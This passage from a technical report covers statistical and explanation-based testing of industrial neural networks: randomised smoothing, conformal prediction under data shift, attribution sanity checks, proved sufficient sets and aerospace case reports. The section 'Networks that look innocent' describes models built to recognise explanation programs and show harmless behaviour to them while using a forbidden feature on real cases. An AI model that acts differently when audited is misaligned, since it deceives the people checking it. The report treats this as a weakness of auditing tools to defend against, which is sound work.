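Testers can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer runs if software generates the inputs. One method in ISO's draft is *multi-level splitting*. In the two-input example, the tester could first estimate how often the output falls below 1, then how often variations of those inputs push it below 0.5, and so on down to 0. If each of six steps had a probability of one in ten, the probability of failure would be one in a million, and each step might need only a few thousand runs. This works for simulated noise, but testers cannot steer a paint supplier's next batch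 towards failure in the same way. A finite sample can also miss a small, isolated region of failures. The draft acknowledges that such methods are not sound, although it claims that they can explore the entire input space.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* uses sampling to obtain a guarantee about every input within a given distance. It replaces the network with a *smoothed classifier*, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each input value. If *p* is a lower limit on the top label's true share of the votes, and *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every change shorter than

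*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels about 920 of 1,000 noisy copies "faulty", which gives a cautious lower limit of 0.9 on the true share. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 in straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

The worst case for the method is a network with a flat boundary between two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the boundary. Moving the input that far towards the boundary would split the votes evenly. With any other shape of boundary, the input would have to move at least as far before the top label lost its majority.

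The boundary in the two-input network is almost flat near the good part at (1, 0.5) and lies 0.75 away, which is three standard deviations when σ is 0.25. The machine therefore accepts about 99.87% of noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.75, the same as the exact calculation. A tester who has to estimate this share from samples gets a smaller radius. If the machine rejects one of 1,000 copies, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rejection rate is at most 0.47%, which gives a radius of 0.65.

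The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so a customer who installs the original network can't rely on it. The smoothed classifier runs the network perhaps hundreds of times for each part. The certificate can also be wrong by chance. At 95% confidence, up to about 50 of 1,000 certified photographs could have a radius that is too large, so a tester certifying many photographs should set a much higher confidence level.

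A radius of 0.32 is also very small for an image. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, each value can change by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than dimming a lamp would change it.

### Calibration

Many networks report a confidence with each label. *Calibration* is the extent to which these figures match the frequency of correct answers, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) explains. When a well-calibrated sorter labels photographs with 90% confidence, about 90% of those labels should be correct. To measure the mismatch, testers often group the predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is the *expected calibration error*. If the sorter labels half the photographs with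 95% confidence and 93% accuracy, and the other half with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, the error is 0.06.

A common correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant using held-out data, and the network's predicted labels stay the same.

Good calibration on a sample does not guarantee anything about new data, nor does it make a network useful. If 5% of parts are faulty and the network reports a 5% chance of a fault for every part, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish faulty parts from sound ones.

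High confidence is even weaker evidence of robustness. ISO's draft suggests that low *entropy*, meaning that the network puts nearly all its probability on one label, indicates greater robustness. But multiplying the two-input network's output by 100, as the designer did in the previous section, lowers the entropy without changing any decision.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives each prediction a range of values, or a set of possible labels, that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a network for maintenance planning predicts how many hours a cutting tool will last. The tester runs it on 99 worn-out tools not used in training, sorts the errors by size, and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 12 hours, every new prediction gets a range of 12 hours either way.

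The range contains the true lifetime with at least 95% probability if the calibration tools and the new tool are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 tools is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th calibration error. The network can be of any kind and doesn't have to be accurate, but an inaccurate network produces wide ranges.

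This probability is an average over all tools and all possible calibration sets. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it does not carry over to subgroups, and that coverage (the share of cases in which the range or set contains the right answer) can fall below the target in a particular deployment. If 80% of parts are blue and the rest are red, a method could reach 95% coverage by covering every blue part but only 75% of the red ones. With 99 calibration tools, the true coverage typically varies by about two percentage points between calibration sets.

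*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) notes that coverage is often inadequate and that the prediction sets can be too cautious. A related method, conformal risk control, instead limits the average of a chosen loss. For the sorter, the loss could be the share of a scratch's pixels that the network misses.

### How the estimates hold up when data change

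*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for engineering. The researchers tested 12 ways of producing 95% ranges, including conformal methods, neural network ensembles and tree-based models, on seven public data sets. For each data set, they compared a random split, a mild change that still overlapped the training data, and a severe change. The severe changes included concrete older than any in the training data, a turbofan engine with an unfamiliar fault, and an air-quality sensor used from autumn into winter.

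On the random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every data set. Under severe change, the 11 methods that always gave a range had average coverage between 40% and 75%, and no method was consistently best. Choosing settings that worked better on the original data helped under mild change but not under severe change. Even under mild change, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

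The remaining method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. It can also abstain, which it did for 85% of cases under severe change. Among the cases it answered, coverage was close to 95% overall but only 67% for the few concrete samples. Abstaining is sensible when the calibration data contain nothing similar, but a factory then needs another way to decide those cases. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting how often a method abstains and splitting calibration data by deployment unit. With several sorting cameras, that would mean keeping all the photographs from each camera on the same side of the split.

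Image classifiers can fail under much smaller changes. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) used ten classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and two newer collections of photographs with the same ten labels. The target coverage was 80%. With calibration on the original data, average coverage fell to 66.2% on one new collection and 63.9% on the other. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled photographs from each new collection restored it to 80.1% and 79.4%, and the average set grew from 0.89 labels to 1.35 and 1.48. (An average below 1 means that some photographs got no label at all.)

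*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) examines the same remedy. Coverage held on the original kind of medical images but failed on images from a different source, and also when only the proportions of the labels changed. For the sorter, a bad batch with many more scratched parts could have this effect even if every scratch looked familiar. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varied the mix of 26 groups of images. A method designed for the worst mix always reached its target coverage, but its coverage was far higher than necessary, which usually means larger prediction sets.

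Good results before deployment may not predict later failures. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of tabular data from the COVID-19 period, validation coverage was mostly near the 90% target, but later coverage ranged from 12% to 100%. Two standard tests detected a change in the data for every task, including those where coverage held up. An alarm from monitoring after deployment would therefore be a reason for the customer to check coverage, not proof that it had failed.

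The evidence on calibration is more mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that temperature scaling made almost no difference under heavy simulated cloud, because the developer had chosen the scaling constant using clear images. For one model, the expected calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models had a lower calibration error on a newly collected test set than on the original one, while the calibration of older models got worse.

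Newer models may therefore need less correction, but a lower calibration error can also result from lower accuracy. A network with 85% accuracy and 75% confidence is underconfident by 10 points. If changed data reduce its accuracy to 77% and its confidence stays the same, it is underconfident by only 2 points, even though it makes more mistakes. A tester should report both accuracy and calibration error.

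### The statistical parts of the ISO series

Technical report 24029-1 (ISO, 2021), the overview for the series, divides robustness tests into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The statistical part covers measures of performance on classification and interpolation (predicting a number), and *contrastive* measures, which compare performance under different conditions. It calls for suitable test data, a stated configuration of the network, metrics that fit the task, and a statistical test to decide whether the network is robust enough. The report provides background rather than requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply" with it would mean little. It also cautions that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance.

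ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft discussed above, is a newer part devoted to statistical methods. ISO members finished voting on it in April 2026, and in June ISO still listed it as under development. It would require testers to set thresholds before the assessment, justify their choice of data, and test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones.

The draft also describes paired data, in which each normal input has a counterpart that differs only in the condition under test. For the sorter, the tester could photograph the same 1,000 parts under a normal lamp and a dimmed one. Suppose the sorter classifies 35 parts correctly only under the normal lamp and 5 correctly only under the dimmed one. Accuracy then drops by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the tester used different parts under each lamp and the accuracies were similar, the margin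 would be about 2 points.

The draft is weaker on how to decide whether a system passes. Under its rule for direct tests of a perturbation, a system is robust if the *measured* failure rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a network with no failures in 30 tests would pass. A contract should instead require the upper confidence limit to be below the threshold.

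## Experiments on explanations of network decisions

Failure rates and calibration errors measure how often a network is right, but not what its answers depend on. The sorting camera could reach 96% accuracy by finding scratches or, if most faulty parts came from a few batches, by reading the batch numbers. Testers who offer interpretability testing try to tell such cases apart.

Testers usually deliver attributions, as a bar chart for sensor readings or a *heat map* for photographs. The heat map's bright colours mark the pixels that contribute most to the output. Some testers also provide a *concept-based description* of what individual units inside the network respond to, such as scratches or printed digits. Others supply a *simplified model* that imitates the network in a form people can read, such as a short formula or a decision tree.

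For the two-input network, a simplified model could be "accept the part if *x*₂ is above −0.25". This model makes the same decisions as the network whenever both hidden units are on. But at voltages (0, −0.4), the network outputs 0.1 and accepts the part, while the simplified model rejects it. A tester who delivers a simplified model should therefore report how often it agrees with the network, and on which inputs.

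### How to compute an attribution

The gradient, which search programs use to find failures, is also the simplest attribution. For the good part at (1, 0.5), it assigns 0 to *x*₁ and 2 to *x*₂. Computing it requires white-box access but only one backward pass through the network.

*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of a signal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the input minus the baseline, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line between them. With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is (0, 2) along the whole line, so *x*₁ gets 0 and *x*₂ gets 1. These values add up to 1, the difference between the output for the part (1.5) and the output for the baseline (0.5).

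*Grad-CAM* works on networks with convolutional layers. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the photograph. The program calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each map and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

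heat map = ReLU(α₁*A*₁ + … + α*ₖAₖ*).

If two maps have weights of 0.8 and −0.3 and values of 2 and 1 in one cell, that cell gets 1.3. Finally, the program stretches the grid over the photograph. With a grid of 7 by 7 cells and a photograph 224 pixels across, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to trace a hairline scratch.

*LIME* needs only black-box access if the tester can see the network's scores. The program makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Its weights are the explanation. For photographs, the program makes the copies by dividing the picture into segments and blanking out random combinations of them.

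The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a tester fits a weighted sum to the two-input network around (1, 0.5), giving every copy equal importance. If each voltage varies by up to 0.25, the weights are 0 and 2, the same as the gradient. If each varies by up to 0.5, the weights are 0.09 and 1.91, and if each varies by up to 1, they are 0.25 and 1.72.

*Shapley values* come from game theory. The program starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. The two-input network has only two orders:

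- If *x*₁ comes first, the output stays at 0.5, and *x*₂ then raises it by 1 to 1.5.
- If *x*₂ comes first, it raises the output by 0.5 to 1, and *x*₁ then adds another 0.5.

The averages are 0.25 for *x*₁ and 0.75 for *x*₂. Calculating such averages exactly requires the output for every combination of switched inputs, four in this case. A picture of 64 segments has more than 10^19 combinations, a number that *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues) gives for LIME. Programs such as SHAP therefore only approximate these averages.

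### Why correct explanations can disagree

| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | Change in the output per unit of drift, close to this part |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | Shares of the rise in output when both voltages grow together from zero |
| Weighted sum, variations of up to 1 | 0.25 | 1.72 | Average slope over a wide range |
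| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | Shares of the rise when the voltages switch on one after the other |
| Shapley values from (1, −0.5) | 0 | 2 | Shares of the difference from a part with those voltages |

According to the gradient, *x*₁ is irrelevant, but the Shapley values in the fourth row attribute a quarter of the result to it. Both results are correct, and which one an engineer needs depends on the purpose. The gradient is enough to conclude that slight drift in the first sensor does no harm. Explaining why this part scores higher than a machine with a dead amplifier requires the Shapley values computed from the baseline (0, 0).

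The last row shows how much the baseline matters. If the engineer compares the good part with a faulty one at (1, −0.5), the first voltage is the same in both, so it gets no credit. For photographs, the baseline is often a black or grey picture, which no camera on the line would take. A report that calls an input "irrelevant" without naming the method and baseline is therefore incomplete. Customers should agree on the question before the tester picks a method.

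### Removing the inputs that matter

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network depends on. The usual test is to remove the inputs with the highest attributions and check whether the output changes more than when other inputs are removed. Setting *x*₂ to zero lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, and setting *x*₁ to zero lowers it to 1. Both rankings pass this test because they put *x*₂ first, but the gradient's attribution of 0 for *x*₁ looks wrong. The test favours the Shapley values, however, because the program also computed them by setting inputs to zero.

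Photographs add a further difficulty because a program cannot remove a pixel, only give it another value. Fel and colleagues point out that if the replacement is grey, pixels that were already grey will seem unimportant. In the sorting camera's photographs, a black mask would hide the importance of a dark scratch. Masked photographs also look unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the mask itself.

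Fel and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on four measures. *Deletion* removes pixels, starting with the most important, and tracks the score, which should fall fast. *Insertion* adds them in the same order to an empty picture, and the score should rise fast. *Fidelity* is the correlation, across random groups of pixels, between a group's total attribution and the drop in score from removing it. *Robustness* measures how small a change to the important pixels alone can flip the label. The table gives the results of six methods on ImageNet photographs.

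| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Fidelity (high is good) | Robustness (low is good) | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | **0.051** | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.809 | 0.1 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.813 | 0.08 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.036 | 0.817 | 0.002 s |
| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | **0.154** | 0.818 | 12 s |
| Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | **0.612** | 30 min |
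| EVA | 0.070 | **0.289** | 0.048 | 0.758 | 65 s |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, RISE blanks out random combinations of regions, and Greedy-AS runs tens of thousands of adversarial searches. EVA, which Fel and colleagues developed, uses a verifier. The bold figures are the best among all 11 methods, and a different method did best on each measure. Greedy-AS did best on robustness partly because that measure uses the same search program Greedy-AS uses to build its explanations. A supplier who could choose the measure after seeing the results could call any of four methods the most faithful, so the contract should name the measure in advance.

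### Small changes to the input

Testers also check whether an explanation stays roughly the same when the input barely changes. For example, the network's outputs for two parts with voltages (0.51, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.5) are 1.5 and 1.49, but the gradient jumps from (0, 2) to (1, 1) because the second hidden unit switches off between them. The Shapley values, computed with (0, 0) as the baseline, change only slightly, from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.245 and 0.745. SmoothGrad makes the change in gradient more gradual and gives about (0.5, 1.5) at the switching point.

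An unstable explanation is hard to use because two nearly identical parts get different reports, but it can still be faithful, as in the example, where both gradients are exactly right. An explanation that is the same for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless, so a tester should never report stability alone.

### Randomising the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a much cruder check, which some widely used methods failed. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. In another version, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than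 guessing on new images.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without a network or training data. People tend to find such outlines convincing because they show the object.

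For integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation between the signed attributions and the original map dropped to about zero almost at once. The maps still looked similar because the method multiplies by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, whatever the weights, so the shape of a bright object on a dark background stays visible. A tester who judged these maps by eye could accept an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

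*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. It used pictures that contained several objects, and networks whose label depended on only one of them, so that the right explanation was known. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed on these tasks. Failure on the original check may therefore depend on the task as well as the method. The paper still accepts the principle that an explanation that does not depend on the network is useless for debugging it.

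Whether a method passes a sanity check can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to several detectors and found that it failed the check for one of them. A certificate that a method "passes the sanity checks" is therefore of limited value, and the tester should repeat the check on the customer's network. This takes little work because it needs only a copy of the network with random weights.

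Explanation methods that score well on other measures still need to be checked for whether their maps change when the network's weights change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that methods which ignore the weights had done very well on those other measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on a new transformer, found that the maps changed greatly, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the model sees.

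### Explanations with a proof behind them

LIME, RISE and similar methods test a sample of input changes and can miss the ones that matter. EVA instead uses the verifiers' bounds, which cover every permitted change. It computes how close the network could come to changing its decision when all inputs vary, and then how much this worst case improves when a group of inputs stays fixed. A large improvement means the group is important.

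The two-input network shows that valid bounds can still give wrong importances. With a drift of up to 0.5 around (1, 0.5), the lowest possible output is 0.5. Fixing *x*₁ leaves it there, and fixing *x*₂ raises it to 1.5, so the exact importances are 0 and 1. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.5, which rises to 0.5 whichever voltage the tester fixes, so both inputs get an importance of 1. The bounds are valid, but they don't prove the ranking, because each importance is a difference between two bounds whose errors need not cancel.

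Tighter bounds raised Fel and colleagues' fidelity score on handwritten digits from 0.222 with interval propagation to 0.428 with a combination of three bounding methods. For ImageNet, the bounds would have been too slow to compute or too loose, so the researchers sampled the values at a late layer and used the verifier only on the rest of the network. The ImageNet figures in the table come from this version, which no longer provides the guarantee.

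Another approach gives customers a statement they can rely on directly. It finds a *sufficient set* of inputs. As long as these inputs keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the label. The set of all inputs is always sufficient, so testers look for a small one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a *minimal* set, which stops being sufficient if the tester drops any input, and a *minimum* set, which has the fewest inputs of any sufficient set.

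For the good part at (1, 0.5), fixing *x*₂ alone is sufficient, however far *x*₁ drifts. Fixing *x*₁ alone is not sufficient, because a drift of 0.8 in *x*₂ leads to a rejection. If both voltages can drift by no more than 0.5, neither needs to be held fixed, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. The smallest sufficient set therefore depends on the permitted change, which the report must state.

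For the part at (0, 1) with a drift of up to 1.3, fixing either voltage guarantees acceptance. The tester can therefore free *x*₁ or *x*₂, but not both, because freeing both allows the failure at (1, −0.3). Each voltage is a minimal set on its own, and a report that gave only one of the two sets could lead the customer to think that the other sensor played no part.

To find a minimal set, a program usually starts with all inputs fixed, frees one, and runs a verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If it can't, the input stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again. A picture with 1,000 pixels needs about 1,000 verifier runs, and the order the program tries the pixels in affects which set it finds. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) saved time by merging similar units into a smaller network, with error bounds ensuring that any set sufficient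 for the small network is sufficient for the original. They also checked the sets that two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, had classified as nearly sufficient.

| Images | Anchors' sets that were sufficient | SIS's sets that were sufficient | Average time to find a proved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 22% | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% | 20 minutes |
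| Traffic signs | 17% | 6% | 2.8 hours |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Anchors and SIS, because they are designed to find sets of pixels that usually preserve the decision, while the comparison counts a set as insufficient if there is even one rare exception. But a customer who reads "these pixels determine the decision" would probably expect no exceptions. Anchors took about a second per image or less, so guaranteeing that there are no exceptions takes between a hundred and tens of thousands of times as much computing.

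Boumazouza and colleagues speed up the search by using linear bounds to free many pixels at once. When they followed this method with an exact verifier, it found smaller sets than the earlier tool VeriX+ on three of four small networks. For one digit classifier, an average of 114 of 784 pixels were enough, and finding them took 34 seconds.

On a larger network for CIFAR-10, with two residual blocks, exact methods ran out of time or memory. The fast method freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average after 32 minutes. Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 for the complete procedure and do not explain the drop, although the later steps should only free more pixels. With either figure, the explanation still contains more than half the picture, and the proof covers only changes of at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A factory manager who received such a map for a photograph of a scratched part would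 learn very little from it, even if the proof is sound. With today's tools, proved sets look more practical for networks with a few sensor inputs.

### Looking at the units inside

Attributions locate what matters in one picture, but don't put a name to it. If the bright area covers a rusty scratch, the network may be reacting to the rust, the scratch or the shadow along its edge. Research on internal components tries to name what each unit has learned. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a tool that does this automatically:

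1. For each unit, collect the image patches that activate it most strongly (about 30 are enough).
2. Pass these patches to a second network that relates pictures to text, such as CLIP, and average the results into one list of numbers.
3. Compare that list with the lists for phrases such as "palm tree", and give the unit the label that fits best, or none if the fit is poor.
4. Calculate how much each unit contributes to the decisions of interest.

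An auditor can then list which concepts are legitimate and look for important units that encode other concepts. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a standard ImageNet classifier. For the label "ox", it relied on horns and fur but also on palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in photographs of oxen. In an audit of 26 labels, they found units for spurious or background concepts for every label, such as snow for "shovel".

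They also tested whether the units affected the network's output, using generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. Pictures with only one of these things were easy to distinguish from pictures of real oxen by their "ox" score. When palm trees, a cart and a person appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half the pictures. This is much better evidence than the labelled units alone, because it shows the effect on the output.

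Dreyer and colleagues next examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found units that respond to red skin, plasters and rulers. They switched off 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output. Accuracy on clean images of melanoma rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%, but the network remained almost as sensitive to these artefacts as before. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless spots by more than 20%. Only retraining the network with artefacts pasted at random into the training images greatly reduced the effect. The units left on after the others were switched off presumably carried the same information, so a list of named units can miss much of what a network relies on.

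SemanticLens also scores the "clarity" of a unit, as the average similarity between the patches that activate it. In user studies with more than 218 participants, the tool's measures of interpretability correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. Clarity does not measure whether a unit is appropriate, so a unit in the sorting camera that responded only to batch numbers would score very well.

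The method depends on a second network trained on the relevant subject. For skin images, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They did not test an industrial network, and a factory would need a similar model for solder joints or painted metal. In the experiments, vision transformers were harder to interpret than convolutional networks because single units more often responded to several unrelated things.

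### Whether people find more faults

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not help the person who reads it. The most relevant trial for industry, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. There, 48 experienced workers each checked 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on sound cases and the accuracy on defective cases.

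| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers clearly did better with heat maps, and took no longer. Most of the gain came from trusting the system when it was right, because the system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, well above that of the workers who saw only the score. The percentages in the last row are less certain because they are based on very few images. The published accuracies imply that the system was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. With heat maps, factory workers accepted fewer of the system's mistakes but radiologists accepted more, which is a risk whenever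 an explanation makes a wrong answer look reasonable.

The trial is good evidence that heat maps can help inspectors judge products, but not that they help testers judge networks. The factory's maps marked where a board deviated from a faultless one, and the workers could check the marked spot themselves. A tester who wants to know whether the network relies on batch numbers can't check this by looking at the board.

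Studies of that second task have been less encouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a study in which 54 people tried to identify defective models using attributions. The faults were a misleading pattern in the training data, wrong training labels, reset weights, and inputs unlike the training data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that, in a study of the same four faults, people relied on the network's predictions rather than the explanations for every fault except the misleading pattern. The paper also describes a program trained to spot wrong labels in place of a person. The program could do this from predictions alone, but with heat maps it was right only 50% to 65% of the time.

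*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) asked people familiar with machine learning to choose between models and to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. Heat maps did not measurably improve their choices or predictions, though the sample was too small to detect a slight improvement.

The exception for misleading patterns matters because a network that reads batch numbers has this fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns in its title that explanations may not reveal such patterns to people who don't already know what to look for. An engineer who suspects the batch number will notice a bright corner in the heat map. But if the network relies on a slight blur across all photographs from one camera, the heat map may show nothing odd, because the blur has no location.

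### Networks that look innocent

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a more serious problem: someone can deliberately build a model to produce harmless explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. A model that recognises the difference can use a forbidden feature on real cases and an innocent one when it detects an explanation program. In a black-box test, the attributions would then describe only the innocent behaviour. Gradient-based methods are also vulnerable, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier attacks that manipulated heat maps.

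Researchers have tried to repair the methods. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, proposes a defence against these attacks on SHAP and LIME and revisits the data on criminal reoffending that Slack and colleagues used. But a defence against known attacks may not withstand an attack designed to defeat it, as happened with many defences against adversarial examples. Proved sufficient sets offer better protection because the verifier covers every input in the domain, which leaves no separate set of test inputs on which a model could behave differently. The protection covers only the domain in the proof, and the verifier needs the weights of the network that the company will use.

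The same weakness can affect an honest customer, because a network can behave oddly on photographs with grey squares in them. A tester can reduce the problem by altering the physical part instead of the image file, because the resulting photograph looks much like any other.

### Evidence or leads

Attributions do contain real information. The gradient is an exact property of the network, Grad-CAM maps change when the weights change, and the units SemanticLens picked out did influence the output. Without such tools, a tester would have to guess which of many possible shortcuts to investigate. The sorting camera might rely on batch numbers, shadows, stains on the belt, the angle of the part or the time of day, and a separate experiment for each would be expensive.

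However, there is a stronger case for treating explanations only as leads to investigate. Different methods give different answers to the same loosely worded question, measures of faithfulness rank the methods differently, and people often fail to spot a network's faults when using the explanations. A reassuring heat map is particularly weak evidence. Guided backpropagation, for instance, could produce a map like the one that reassured the developers in TÜV AUSTRIA's audits even from an untrained network. A suspicious map is more useful because the tester can investigate it further.

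Suppose the heat maps of 200 scratched parts highlight the batch number. The tester can replace the number on each part with one from a batch that had few defects, photograph the part again under the same lamp, and count how many labels change from "faulty" to "good". As a control, the tester reprints the original numbers on another 200 scratched parts, since fresh ink alone might change the labels. If 60 labels change with the new numbers and 2 with the old ones, the network relies on the batch number, and the customer can accept this without trusting any attribution method. If about 2 change in both groups, the heat maps were misleading or the effect was too small to matter for these parts.

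A set of inputs that has been proved sufficient for a decision needs no such confirmation within the domain of the proof. For the machine with two voltages, the tester can give the customer a proof that the second voltage alone guarantees acceptance of the part at (1, 0.5). The customer can use this result, for instance, to decide which sensor to replace first.

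## Case reports from industry

Several aerospace companies have published assessments of their own networks, and a French research programme has described a method its partners tried on industrial networks. These reports give some idea of how proofs, searches and perturbation tests work outside a laboratory and how much companies are willing to disclose.

### Collins Aerospace and the life of bearings

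Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has a neural network that estimates the *remaining useful life* of mechanical bearings, the time left before a bearing needs replacing. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. If it is too high, a worn bearing could stay in an aircraft, and if it is too low, the airline throws away a good one.

Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the network together and published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023. According to EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they used formal and statistical methods to check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. Collins developed the network and helped assess it, so this was not a third-party test.

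Collins also contributed a benchmark on remaining life to the verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe three convolutional networks of different sizes, trained on sensor data from a component that degraded during flight. The benchmark has three types of property:

- *Robustness*: between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate should stay close to its original value.
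- *Monotonicity*: inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate should respond in the expected direction. For example, more vibration should not lengthen a bearing's estimated life.
- *If-then rules*: if the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate should lie in a given range too.

An aircraft engineer can judge all three without knowing how the network works, but the percentages need more explanation. If a sensor measures from 0 to 10 and currently reads 0.5, a 40% change could mean 0.2 (40% of the reading) or 4 (40% of the range). The number of changed inputs also matters, because these networks take readings from several successive moments. A drifting sensor changes all its readings, so if the network used 30 readings from each sensor, a property that changes only 16 inputs would not cover the drift.

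The robustness and monotonicity properties are local. A script picks random points from the test data and writes a property around each. The Collins requirements were global, but Kirov, Rollini and colleagues replaced them with local properties at the test points so that existing tools could handle them efficiently (*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, 2023). They then combined abstract interpretation with simulations that look for counterexamples.

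The local properties may leave most of the domain unchecked. If each one covers 40% of the range of each of 16 inputs, it covers 0.4^16 of the domain, or about 4 in 10 million, and 10,000 such properties would cover at most 0.43%. Real readings are not spread evenly, so the share of realistic inputs covered could be much higher, but someone would have to measure it. Kirov and colleagues left the evidence for this step, and any mathematical limit on its error, to future work.

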